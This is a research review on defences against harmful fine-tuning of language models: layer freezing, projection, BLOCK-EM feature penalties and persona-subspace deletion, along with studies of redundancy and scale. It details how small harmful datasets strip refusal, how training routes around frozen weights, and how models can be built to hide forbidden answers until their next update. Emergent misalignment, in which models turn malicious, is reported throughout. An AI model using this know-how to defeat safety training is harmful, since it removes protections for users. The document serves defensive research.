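| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% | 98–100% | 64–86% |

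At 5%, the freeze prevented most of the damage on both measures. The model still made most of the gains on the customer's task that it would have made without the freeze.

A provider can also freeze almost all of a model's layers. With only the last layer trainable, OLMo-2-13B still refused 90% to 96% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and Llama-Guard classified none of its answers as harmful. Some of that protection came from having only one layer to train, because refusal also stayed at 58% to 96% in the control, where only the first layer was trainable. With two trainable layers, location clearly mattered, since refusal was 71% to 78% when they were the last two and 1% to 3% when they were the first two.

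The same freeze failed on Llama. Training its last layer alone cut refusal to at most 3% and made 45% to 62% of answers harmful. Lu and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B when they found that a penalty on activations two layers before the end gave little protection. Their result may therefore reflect Llama more than language models in general, and repeating the experiment on OLMo-2-13B would help test this.

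Lee and colleagues measured how well models learned the customer's task, but only for models with 14 trainable layers. A model with just one trainable layer may be safe but of little use to a customer with a demanding task.

### Whether any directions belong to safety alone

A more precise defence might block particular directions of change instead of freezing whole layers. For *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, researchers looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They started from the change that alignment had made to each weight matrix,

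V = W_aligned − W_base

and put its k strongest output directions into the columns of a matrix U. They could then split any later fine-tuning update ΔW into two parts:

ΔW = UUᵀΔW + (I − UUᵀ)ΔW

The first term is the part of the update in the alignment directions, and the second is everything else.

They fine-tuned the models on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples. Both updates had about the same share of their squared length in the alignment directions, no more than in randomly chosen directions. If the alignment directions were specific to safety, the harmful update should have had a much larger share there than the maths update.

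The alignment directions did affect behaviour more than random directions. On Llama-3.2-1B, keeping only the part of the update that lay in the strongest half of the alignment directions preserved 56% of the rise in harmfulness and 52% of the gain in maths, compared with about 44% and 41% for a random half. The researchers conclude that the alignment directions matter for learning in general.

Their results for Llama-2-7B differ more between harm and maths. The strongest half preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness, against 21% to 25% for a random half, but only 60% of the maths gain, against 50% for a random half. In that model, at least, the alignment directions seem to matter more for harm than for maths. The overlap is still far too large for a defender to block those directions without affecting the customer's task, but it evidently varies between models.

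Removing the alignment directions didn't reduce harmfulness without also reducing usefulness either. The researchers trained models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, then deleted the part of the update in those directions. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when they deleted random directions, but maths performance fell faster, so deleting random directions was the better defence in this test.

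The directions that matter for safety might still be somewhere other than the strongest alignment directions. To check, the researchers compared the main directions of the updates with one another. If Q₁ and Q₂ hold the main directions of two updates, k₁ and k₂ in number, their overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

which is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Harmful training and alignment push safety in opposite directions, so a part of weight space devoted to safety should appear in both. But the harmful update overlapped most with the maths update. The researchers found a similar lack of separation in the models' activations, where two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with maths prompts.

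These comparisons cover only the strongest directions, and a safety direction could be weak. Two long, thin clouds of points lying side by side have the same main direction, yet a line between them can separate them perfectly. Something similar seems to be true of harmful and harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the original models' activations and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned models. Depending on the model and layer, it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one between 75% and 99.5% of the time, so a model can evidently keep the distinction after losing the tendency to refuse. The prompts were almost as separable in models that had never had safety training as in their aligned versions, which means the distinction comes mostly from pretraining.

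Some projection defences don't need directions that belong only to safety. Peng and colleagues collect the inputs X that reach a layer on sample harmful prompts and find the directions in which those inputs hardly vary. A matrix Π keeps those directions and deletes the rest, so that

(ΔWΠ)X ≈ 0

Any update the method allows barely changes the layer's outputs on the sample prompts, as long as the layer's inputs stay the same. If harmful and ordinary prompts share many directions, the method still protects the sample but blocks more of what a customer wants the model to learn. The overlap results are therefore better evidence of how much such a defence restricts useful learning than of whether it can work.

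### How much protection a provider can expect

A provider can expect freezing the right weights to protect some models against a handful of harmful examples. The number of harmful examples probably matters more than their share of the data. In Lee and colleagues' mixture, 5% meant five harmful examples, and the freeze also held when the training data was five harmful examples and nothing else. At the same share, a customer's 1,000 examples would include 50 harmful ones, and Llama's freeze had already failed at 25. In a large dataset, even 1% of harmful data might therefore be too much.

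Training for longer might also weaken the protection. Every freeze run that used LoRA lasted three epochs, so a run on five harmful examples alone took only about six training steps. If freezing mainly slows the loss of refusal, more epochs on the same five examples could still remove refusal. Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harmfulness against training time, since a result at one fixed length may show only that a defence delays the damage. They tested other defences, but a provider could easily make the same plot for a freeze and then limit the number of epochs it offers.

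Such limits help only while the provider runs the training, and they help much less when a customer deliberately includes many harmful examples. Repairing the weights afterwards isn't dependable either, since an informed attacker also defeated a repair method that Lee and colleagues tested.

Whether a freeze succeeds also depends on what the provider wants to prevent. With only its last layer trainable, Qwen2.5-14B refused 7% to 10% of harmful requests after the attack, but Llama-Guard rated at most 3% of its answers harmful. This could reasonably count as a success if the provider wants to keep users from getting dangerous help, but not if it wants the model to keep refusing. Llama-3.1-8B failed by both standards. These experiments tested safety only with harmful requests, so they don't show whether a freeze prevents emergent misalignment, in which a model gives malicious answers to innocent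 questions.

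## Does training build a new mechanism or reach the old one through other weights?

When freezing some weights fails to prevent a harmful behaviour, training has produced it by changing the unfrozen weights. These may act on the same internal feature that the frozen weights would have, or on a different one. A feature is a direction, or a small group of directions, in the residual stream that later layers respond to. A defender can guard one feature no matter how many weights write to it, but this does not work if training can keep switching to other features.

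For example, suppose a model complies with a harmful request when f + g is above 1, where f and g are two features that both start at zero:

f = w₁ + w₂ and g = w₃

If the defender freezes w₁, training can raise f through w₂ instead. Holding f at zero would block both routes, but training might then raise w₃. If freezing w₁ fails, the defender can't tell from that failure whether training used w₂ or w₃, and so can't tell whether holding f at zero would help.

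### Where the idea of alternative pathways came from

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) described in detail how safety training bypasses the harmful parts of a model. A month later, Wei and colleagues suggested a bypass in the other direction, in which fine-tuning creates new pathways around frozen weights.

Their model was GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. The output of each MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

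MLP(x) = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The key vector kᵢ determines how strongly neuron i responds to the stream x, σ is the nonlinear function, and the value vector vᵢ is what the neuron adds to the stream. Lee, Bai and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the stream, then looked for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weight vector. Several of these made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one of them from the stream at the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

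Training with DPO, which rewarded non-toxic continuations over toxic ones, lowered the score to 0.208. The toxic value vectors hardly changed. Instead, tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the stream, and the toxic neurons responded less to the shifted stream. When Lee, Bai and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, the score went back up to 0.458, with almost no change in perplexity. (Multiplying a key vector by ten can't turn a negative response into a positive one, so those neurons had probably still been responding weakly.)

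In this case, many weights acted through one shift in the residual stream. Safety training also left the toxic mechanism in place, so later training could bring toxicity back without building anything new. But the study only looked at toxicity in a small model from 2019, and nobody blocked the shift to test whether training would develop another way to avoid the toxic neurons. Harmful fine-tuning may also behave differently because it usually lacks DPO's penalty for moving away from the original model. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect that this penalty spread the changes so thinly.

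### Locating the weights again after a freeze

Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, set out to test the alternative-pathways hypothesis. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples and gave each weight a score:

score = average of |(θ_tuned − θ₀) × ∂L/∂θ₀|

L is the loss on harmful answers. The score estimates how much moving that one weight changed the loss. It resembles the score that Wei and colleagues used, but it uses the weight's movement instead of its value.

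Poppi and colleagues took the top 20% of weights for harmful prompts in each of several languages and kept those shared by all the languages. To check that these weights mattered, they copied them from the fine-tuned model into the original. With Qwen, this raised the rate of harmful answers to English requests from 0% to 31.7%, compared with 50.8% for the fully fine-tuned model.

Poppi and colleagues then froze those weights, repeated the harmful fine-tuning and located the important weights again. The new set shared no weights with the old one, and copying it into the original model gave a rate of 30.5%. They took the two results together as confirmation that training had used an alternative pathway.

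The score guarantees zero overlap, so finding none isn't evidence of anything. A frozen weight doesn't move, so its score is zero however large its gradient is, and it can't reach the top 20%. The overlap would have been zero even if training had reached the same feature as before, or if the second fine-tune had failed to make the model harmful.

The 30.5% is evidence that other weights can produce the unsafe behaviour, but it may overstate how easily they do so. Judging by the overlaps between languages, the first set held about 9% of the weights and the second nearly 20%, so it took about twice as many weights to get the same effect.

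Neither result identifies the feature involved, but the results across languages are a better clue. After harmful training only in English, Qwen also gave harmful answers to 48.6% of Chinese requests and 40.0% of Bengali ones, up from 0% and 9%. The weights located after the freeze had much the same effect in these languages as those located before it (16.2% and 20.0% in Chinese, 30.8% and 29.8% in Bengali). This is consistent with both sets of weights acting on a feature that all the languages share. Testing that idea requires looking at activations, but Poppi and colleagues looked only at weights.

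### Blocking 20 features

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) constrained features instead of weights. It studied emergent misalignment, so its results may not apply to refusal. The main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was fine-tuned on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. After one epoch, 40% of its answers to a separate set of 29 prompts were misaligned, compared with none before.

They looked for the responsible features with a sparse autoencoder that splits the output of layer 20 (of 32) into about 131,000 features. They chose 20 of them in three steps:

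1. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 other prompts, and kept the 250 features whose average activation had risen most and the 250 whose activation had fallen most.
2. They pushed each feature in the harmful direction in the original model, to see whether this caused misaligned answers, and in the opposite direction in the misaligned model, to see whether it repaired them. This left at most 80 features.
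3. They tested each remaining feature at the greatest strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. From the features that could both cause and repair misalignment, they took the 20 that repaired it best.

They then added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

λ × max(0, z(θ) − z(θ₀))²

where z is the feature's activation on an answer token in the training data. For a feature that falls with misalignment, the two activations swap places. If a rising feature has an activation of 2 in the original model, a fine-tuned activation of 5 costs 9λ, but an activation of 1 costs nothing. The penalty is one-sided, so it leaves training free to move the feature in the harmless direction.

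With λ at 1,000, misalignment fell from 40% to 21% and almost all answers remained coherent. With λ at 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers became incoherent. Also freezing the layers above layer 20 worked better, lowering misalignment from 38% to 3% with little extra incoherence. In all but the most extreme settings, the model still learnt to give bad financial advice. This was a demanding test because the constraint had to stop one kind of bad behaviour without stopping another.

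Penalising the same 20 features also reduced misalignment from other kinds of training data, including bad legal advice and code with security flaws. Across six such datasets, the average reduction was 93% at a λ of 13,000. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, and penalising the 20 that had changed most reduced misalignment only partly. Different harmful datasets therefore seem to cause misalignment through many of the same features when those features are not penalised.

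When Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of penalised features, misalignment dropped sharply when the number reached about 13. Penalising only the three features added just before the drop had little effect, so the protection came from penalising enough features together.

### Why the misalignment came back

With λ at 3,000, misalignment was back to about 32% after two epochs, and it also returned gradually at higher penalty strengths. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so training hadn't just moved the blocked features despite the penalty. A stricter limit on the same 20 features would probably have failed too.

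Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. One is that the features changed meaning during training, so the penalty no longer applied to what it was meant to target. They found that the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations at layer 20 accurately throughout training. This is fairly weak evidence against that explanation, because the autoencoder can fit the activations well overall even if a few features have changed meaning.

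Misalignment came back even when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, so changes in those layers aren't necessary for its return. When they aren't frozen, those layers could still learn to recover the misaligned behaviour. The penalty can't influence them, since its gradient reaches only the layers up to the one it measures.

They also patched the relapsed model while it wrote its answers, replacing the layer-20 state of each new token with the original model's. Misaligned answers disappeared, with no incoherent answers and only 2% refusals. The upper layers, as training had left them, couldn't produce the misalignment from the original states, so whatever drove it was already in the stream by layer 20. (This doesn't mean the upper layers could never learn to. With Llama's lower layers frozen, harmful training moved the damage to refusal about ten layers further up.)

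Ustaomeroglu and Qu favour the third explanation, that training used other features at layer 20 or earlier. They repeated their search on the relapsed model and found another 20 features that could cause and repair misalignment. On a score that adds the two effects, the new features averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original ones. Penalising a combined set of 100 features from both searches kept misalignment lower at every strength and epoch they compared.

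That last result is weaker than it looks because it compares 100 features with 20. In the one-epoch experiments, the number of features mattered much more than which search they came from. Penalising 100 features from the first search alone would show whether the new ones made a difference.

### New features or more of the same one

Even if training did use other features, it may not have built a new mechanism. A sparse autoencoder is one way to divide up the residual stream, and a single broad property could be spread over dozens of its features. Suppose the later layers respond to the sum of 30 features, and misalignment appears when that sum has risen by 6. If nothing is blocked, each feature has to rise by 0.2 on average. If a defender blocks 20 of them, the other 10 have to rise by 0.6 on average, which takes longer but has the same effect on the later layers. A search of the relapsed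 model would then find features that seemed new, but the model would still be using the same mechanism, and blocking all 30 features would stop it.

The original 20 features may also have become active again on the unrelated test prompts. The penalty covers only answers in the training data, which were about money, so its low value doesn't rule this out. Ustaomeroglu and Qu could check by measuring the 20 features on the test prompts in the relapsed model. If the features are high there, the model has learnt to suppress the old mechanism in one context and use it in others, and a defender should penalise it on a wider range of text.

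### Why blocking the last layer worked less well

Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the whole procedure at layer 32, the last one, and found it much less effective there than at layer 20. Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), by contrast, protected refusal only when Lu and colleagues applied it at the last layer.

Part of the difference may arise because the autoencoder for layer 32 came from the base version of Llama, not the chat version that Ustaomeroglu and Qu were fine-tuning. But SBR also holds the entire final hidden state in place, while BLOCK-EM holds only a small set of features, and an output doesn't have to depend on any particular 20 features of that state.

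The two methods also act on different tokens. SBR acts at the end of a harmful prompt, while BLOCK-EM acts on the words of the training answers. Activations in the last layer are closely tied to the next word, and the words in bad financial advice have little in common with those in, say, an answer about seizing power. A feature at layer 20 can probably represent something more general, such as recklessness, that affects both kinds of answer.

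Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tried penalizing any change in the model's next-word probabilities on the training data, which covers the whole output. For the same reduction in misalignment, the model learned less of the financial task than it did with BLOCK-EM, as one would expect when the penalty and the task affect the same words. A fairer test of SBR would anchor the final state on general questions instead. SBR might still fail, because answers to open questions have no standard opening that determines the rest of the answer the way "I cannot" often does.

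### Removing a whole subspace

The best evidence for a feature that training can't easily replace comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Nadaf looked for the feature before doing any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same text twice, describing the writer once as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. Because the text was identical, the difference between the two residual streams should mostly reflect the description of the writer. The main directions of that difference form the persona subspace, which has at most four dimensions, out of 5,120, at each of layers 18, 24 and 30.

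During fine-tuning on risky financial advice, Nadaf deleted this subspace from the stream at every token:

h ← h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are the directions to delete. Unlike a penalty, this leaves nothing for training to trade off. Nadaf stopped deleting the subspace before testing the model, so the results reflect what the weights had learnt. The table gives the share of misaligned answers on a set of 83 questions:

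| What Nadaf removed | When | Misaligned answers | Without removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace, from the stream | During training | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| Random subspace of the same size, from the stream | During training | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace, from the weight updates | During training | 26.6% | 26.7% |
| Persona subspace, from the stream | Only while answering | 17.7% | 27.9% |

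Adding the subspace's main direction to the original model, without fine-tuning it, also caused misalignment. The misalignment rate rose with the amount added, reaching 45.4% while nearly all answers were still coherent. Adding a random direction had no such effect. The original model therefore already contains a feature that can produce the behaviour.

The weight-update result is the most relevant to the dispute over local constraints. Nadaf stopped the trained matrices from changing along the persona directions, and misalignment developed as usual. One explanation is that a layer wrote to some other direction, which a later layer then converted into the persona feature. That would be a clear case of reaching the old mechanism through other weights. Nadaf could confirm it by measuring the persona subspace in the resulting model. (The comparison with the first row isn't exact, because this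 run trained fewer of the model's matrices.)

A separate experiment supports the same conclusion. Nadaf edited the output matrices so that they couldn't write to the persona subspace directly, then repeated the reading test. About 97% of the persona signal remained in the subspace the edit was meant to clear. Other parts of the model could evidently supply it, even without further training.

Nadaf also compared three published models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. All three had shifted the stream in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 for random adapters. This result is more informative than Lu and colleagues' finding that weight updates were nearly perpendicular, because it compares the updates' effects on the stream.

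The bottom row is less encouraging because deleting the subspace from an already misaligned model removed only about a third of the misalignment. Either the finished model had other ways to produce it, or deleting the subspace at three layers let the layers in between restore it. Nadaf's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What the zero leaves open

The deletion that lowered the rate from 27.7% to 0.0% also stopped the fine-tuned model from giving the risky financial advice it had been trained to give, which it otherwise gave about 90% of the time. The two measures aren't independent, since Nadaf judged both by how aligned the answers were, but the model may have learned nothing from the bad advice. In that case the experiment doesn't show that a defender can block the broad misalignment and still let the model learn the narrow behaviour. BLOCK-EM did let the model learn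 it, but its protection wore off. Giving reckless financial advice may itself be part of the persona, in which case no constraint could fully separate it from the broad misalignment.

During training, the model may have learnt to give bad advice by a route that works only while the persona subspace is deleted. The deletion was turned off before testing, so the subspace's normal cautious signal could have overridden what the model had learnt. If the same model gave bad advice when tested with the deletion still on, that would show that training had produced a replacement mechanism after all.

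The random control is also weak because, although it removed the same number of dimensions, a random subspace carries much less of the stream than one the model uses heavily. A better control would remove an unrelated subspace that the model uses just as much. Nadaf did rule out the possibility that the deletion worked by damaging the model's general assistant character, since removing only the part of the persona subspace unrelated to that character still gave 0.0%.

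A score of zero on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee the misalignment is gone, either. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three other ways to prevent emergent misalignment, including mixing in good data and training further afterwards. Models that showed no misalignment on standard tests could still become misaligned when the prompt contained cues from the bad training examples. Nadaf found signs of the same problem in a model defended by editing its weights, but that wasn't the model that scored zero.

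### Concept ablation and longer training

Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, also deletes chosen directions from the residual stream during training. It finds them by comparing the original model with one that is already misaligned, so the defender must first fine-tune a misaligned model. According to Nadaf, the method reduced misalignment about tenfold. Nadaf's approach avoids the extra fine-tuning and gives stronger evidence that the feature was already in the original model.

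Long runs matter more than the size of the first reduction for judging whether training can replace a feature. Nadaf trained one model for two epochs with the persona subspace deleted, and only 0.024% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 25.3% without the deletion. BLOCK-EM had already failed by two epochs. The most likely reason for the difference is that deleting a whole subspace leaves fewer related directions available than penalising 20 features, as BLOCK-EM does. But Nadaf's model hadn't learnt the bad advice, so the comparison isn't fair. Two epochs is also short compared with the 50 that Lu and colleagues used.

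Related methods have had mixed results. Nadaf cites work by Runjin Chen and colleagues in which penalizing a single trait direction failed because training expressed the trait along other directions. Drake and Eberstadt, whom Nadaf also cites, pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during training, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the push. Misalignment fell when they instead deleted the persona directions in models of two other sizes.

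These findings make it likely that ordinary harmful fine-tuning mostly uses features the model already has, but they don't show what happens once a defender blocks those features. Narrow penalties could have failed because training built replacements, or because the penalties missed part of the original feature.

### An experiment that could separate the two readings

Refusal would be easier to test because researchers can already identify a direction in the stream that it depends on. The models from *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that lost refusal, both with and without their lower layers frozen, would be a good starting point. At each token, researchers could restore only the part of the stream along the refusal direction to its original value, instead of restoring the whole stream at one layer.

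If restoring the refusal direction to its original value brought refusal back in models both with and without frozen layers, training had suppressed the same feature through different weights. If refusal returned only in the models without frozen layers, freezing had pushed training towards a different feature. The test can distinguish these cases because it adds nothing beyond the original value, so it would change nothing if training had left the refusal direction alone and worked through something else. The control would be to restore an unrelated direction that accounts for as much of the residual stream.

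That test would identify the feature training used, but not whether training could have succeeded without it. To find out, researchers would have to hold the refusal direction at its original value throughout harmful fine-tuning, and keep training until the model fitted the harmful examples as well as an unconstrained model. If the model then complied with new harmful requests, the feature was replaceable. If it couldn't fit the examples however long it trained, but could still learn harmless tasks, a defender could guard the feature. The model might also fit the examples but still refuse new requests, which would mean it had memorised the answers without becoming generally compliant.

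The same design would work for emergent misalignment, with the persona subspace in place of the refusal direction. Researchers should test each model with the constraint on and off, and with prompts that resemble the bad training data. They should also include a harmless skill in the training data and measure it separately from alignment, to distinguish a successful defence from a failure to learn anything.

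## Is redundancy the cause, or do other explanations fit as well?

The case for redundancy rests mostly on defences that failed. When fine-tuning removes refusal despite a defence that restricts part of the model, researchers attribute the failure to the model's billions of spare weights. But the models whose defences held also had billions of spare weights, so researchers have to vary redundancy to find out whether it makes the difference.

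### What redundancy predicts

If spare capacity is the cause, a given constraint should fail more easily as capacity grows, with the data, the length of training and the blocked behaviour held fixed. In the model with n equal paths, the shortest update that removes refusal has length 2/√n. A distance limit of 0.1 therefore blocks this update when n is 100 and its length is 0.2, but allows it when n is 10,000 and its length is 0.02.

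Freezing half the paths should double the number of training steps, whatever n is. The larger model still needs fewer steps in total, but comparing each frozen model only with its own unfrozen version would show no effect of size. The effect of size could also level off if complying with harmful requests takes very little capacity, because every model above some modest size would have enough.

A clean test would apply the same constraint to several sizes of one model family, train each on the same harmful data, and measure how long the constraint delays the harm. Nobody seems to have run this test in full. The closest experiments vary capacity without a local constraint, or study something other than refusal.

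### Varying the number of trainable weights

The most direct argument from capacity comes from Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*. They start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each a prompt x and an answer y that the model must not give. A model f with weights θ is aligned in the ordinary sense if

f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair in O

A model is robustly aligned with respect to a dataset V if it remains aligned after one gradient step on V, whatever the step size. The first theorem shows that ordinary alignment doesn't imply robust alignment, and that no amount of testing a model's answers can distinguish the two.

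The proof relies on different weights computing the same function. For example, a network with output w₂w₁x returns x when both weights are 1, and also when w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1. If we train each version for one step on the input 1 with a target of 1.1, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, the first version's output moves from 1 to 1.02 and the second's from 1 to 2.00. Both versions gave the same outputs before training, so nobody could have predicted this difference from those outputs.

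For a real layer, Bakman and colleagues replace the factor of 10 with an invertible matrix A, which multiplies one weight matrix while its inverse multiplies the next. With enough hidden neurons, they can choose A so that a training step on harmless data makes the model give a forbidden answer to an unrelated prompt. Each additional forbidden answer adds equations that A must satisfy, and a wider hidden layer gives A more entries to satisfy them with. Their second theorem proves that the number of forbidden answers hidden in a model this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden parameters.

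They also built such models by training Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well until the next update. After one step on 32 everyday examples from Alpaca, the altered Llama model's share of safe answers to one set of harmful requests fell from 95% to 9%, while the original model stayed at 97%. When the step used maths problems instead, the altered model still gave 92% safe answers, so the trigger depended on the kind of data.

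To test the effect of capacity, the researchers gave Llama-3.2-3B adapters of rank 2, 4, 8 and 16 and counted how many random ten-token sequences the model could hide. A sequence counted if the model gave it a probability of at most 0.1 before the update and at least 0.9 afterwards. The maximum number grew roughly in line with the rank. The abstract describes this as an effect of model scale, but the experiment used one model and varied only the adapter.

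Hidden misalignment is related to rerouting, but it measures how much bad behaviour a designer can store in a model for later release, whereas the dispute over local constraints is about what ordinary fine-tuning can reach when part of the model is off limits. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that normal training produces such fragile models. Random sequences also need far more capacity than refusal probably does, since ten random tokens from Llama's vocabulary carry about 170 bits, while refusing or complying may be close to a single choice. Given how much information the sequences carry, it isn't surprising that an adapter with twice as many numbers can store about twice as many of them.

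Results on safety behaviour itself are mixed. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that rank-one adapters on the MLP layers of a 14-billion-parameter model were enough for safety training, and higher ranks did not improve the results. If removing refusal is as simple as adding it, capacity beyond a very low level makes no difference. In text-to-image models, by contrast, *SPQR* (2025) found that raising the rank from 4 to 16 made harmless fine-tuning more damaging to safety. But a higher rank may let a model learn more from the same run, so the extra damage could come from the amount learned.

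### Varying the size of the model

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether larger models are more prone to emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters on code with security flaws. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on secure code. Both copies completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They measured emergent misalignment as the gap between the two copies' scores.

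Only two of the open models showed a significant gap on both random seeds. DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, had gaps of 3.1 and 4.4 points, and Qwen3-235B had gaps of 1.0 and 1.2. Three more did so on one seed. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. Most of that correlation comes from the models above 200 billion parameters. When the training data was reckless medical advice, the correlation rose to 0.90, although all 12 models tested became misaligned to some extent.

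The redundancy argument predicts this, but other explanations fit too. A larger model may generalise more broadly from narrow data, whether or not it has more ways to produce the same behaviour. The models that were better aligned at the start also deteriorated more, even after Schreiber and Goldstein allowed for size.

The timing of the misalignment also suggests that the length of training played a part. In the seven code runs that produced misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before it appeared. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still safe at step 8 of 40, when it had learned at least 93% of the task. The capacity to learn insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to cause broad misalignment, which appeared with further training. With medical advice, however, misalignment appeared early, and stopping training before it did meant leaving more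 than a tenth of the task unlearned.

Comparing models after a fixed number of steps can also confuse capacity with how much each model has learned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that misalignment usually rises as the loss on the training data falls. If larger models fit the same data faster, they will look more vulnerable after 40 steps even if size has no effect of its own. Comparing models at the same loss would avoid this problem.

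The link with size doesn't appear in a broader set of tests on smaller models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on each of 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour and expressed each change as a share of the room for it to get worse:

shift = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

where r is the rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards.

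| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The rank correlation between size and shift in this table is about −0.12, which is negligible. Comparisons within a family are more informative, because the models have more in common. Gemma-3 with 12 billion parameters was no more susceptible than the 4-billion version, and Qwen3-32B was slightly less susceptible than Qwen3-8B. Each combination had only one training seed, and part of Ministral's score may reflect a general loss of ability. The two studies don't strictly conflict, because Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70 billion parameters and the trend in the other study depends on models above 200 billion.

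Qwen3.8-27B could be an accidental test of a local constraint. In 48 of its 64 layers, a state-space pathway replaces ordinary attention. This pathway had no adapters, though the MLP in every layer did. Domingues and colleagues suggest that this limited coverage explains the near-zero shift. If they are right, restricting training to part of a model prevented emergent misalignment even though the layers with adapters contained billions of weights. But Gemma-4-31B, the other very recent model, also changed little, so newer safety training may be the reason. Putting adapters on the state-space pathway would show which explanation is right.

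Evidence from mixture-of-experts models is just as inconclusive. These models use only some of their weights for each token, yet *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) found that they lost less safety than dense models after training on maths reasoning. However, the two open models with consistent misalignment in Schreiber and Goldstein's tests were both mixture-of-experts models.

### Relearning removed knowledge at different sizes

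Work on removing knowledge offers better-controlled comparisons of model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on data with the medical content filtered out. They then fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted that text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Larger models needed less of this fine-tuning as a proportion of their pretraining. The proportion fell fastest with size for models that had learned medicine and then undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge.

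That looks like support for redundancy, but pretraining itself gets longer as models grow, so the proportion can fall without relearning getting any easier. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, give the actual amounts. They trained four sizes of model from scratch and counted the millions of tokens of medical text that each needed in order to match an unfiltered model:

| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering, with suppression during pretraining |
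|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With the first two methods, relearning was only slightly easier in a model nine times larger. The unlearning figure fell about tenfold as a share of pretraining, almost entirely because the larger model was pretrained on about nine times as much text.

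The last column shows the opposite pattern. Every 50 steps of pretraining, Glarou and Jaggi took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. Relearning then took five times as much text in the largest model as in the smallest, even though the largest had a weaker suppression setting. More weights therefore don't make every safeguard easier to undo. However, Glarou and Jaggi restricted nothing during fine-tuning and studied knowledge in small models, so their results don't rule out an effect of size on local constraints.

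### Safety training that changes only the first few tokens

Refusal may instead be easy to remove because safety training is shallow and mainly changes how an answer begins. Qi and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning has its largest effect on the first few tokens of an answer, which supports this explanation.

In trying to deepen the safety training, they also varied the supposed cause, which few tests of redundancy do. They trained a model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, and it held up better against harmful fine-tuning than the original did. Both models had the same number of weights, so the difference came from the safety training.

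Shallowness can't be the whole explanation, because a fine-tuned model may begin a refusal and then give harmful content. Safety training can also affect an answer well past its opening. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, measured the probability that three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gave to each token of an answer about wishing to kill dangerous humans. The instruction-tuned version, which had been safety-trained, gave the tokens less and less probability as the answer became more unethical.

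Shallow training reduces the amount of redundancy needed, but some is still required. If a model only has to change its first few words to stop refusing, a small set of free weights may be enough. But if only one set of weights could change those words, freezing that set would still protect refusal, so some redundancy is needed to explain why fine-tuning works with part of the model frozen. Spare weights matter much less when the constraint acts on the first tokens themselves, as Qi and colleagues' did.

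### An ability that was there all along

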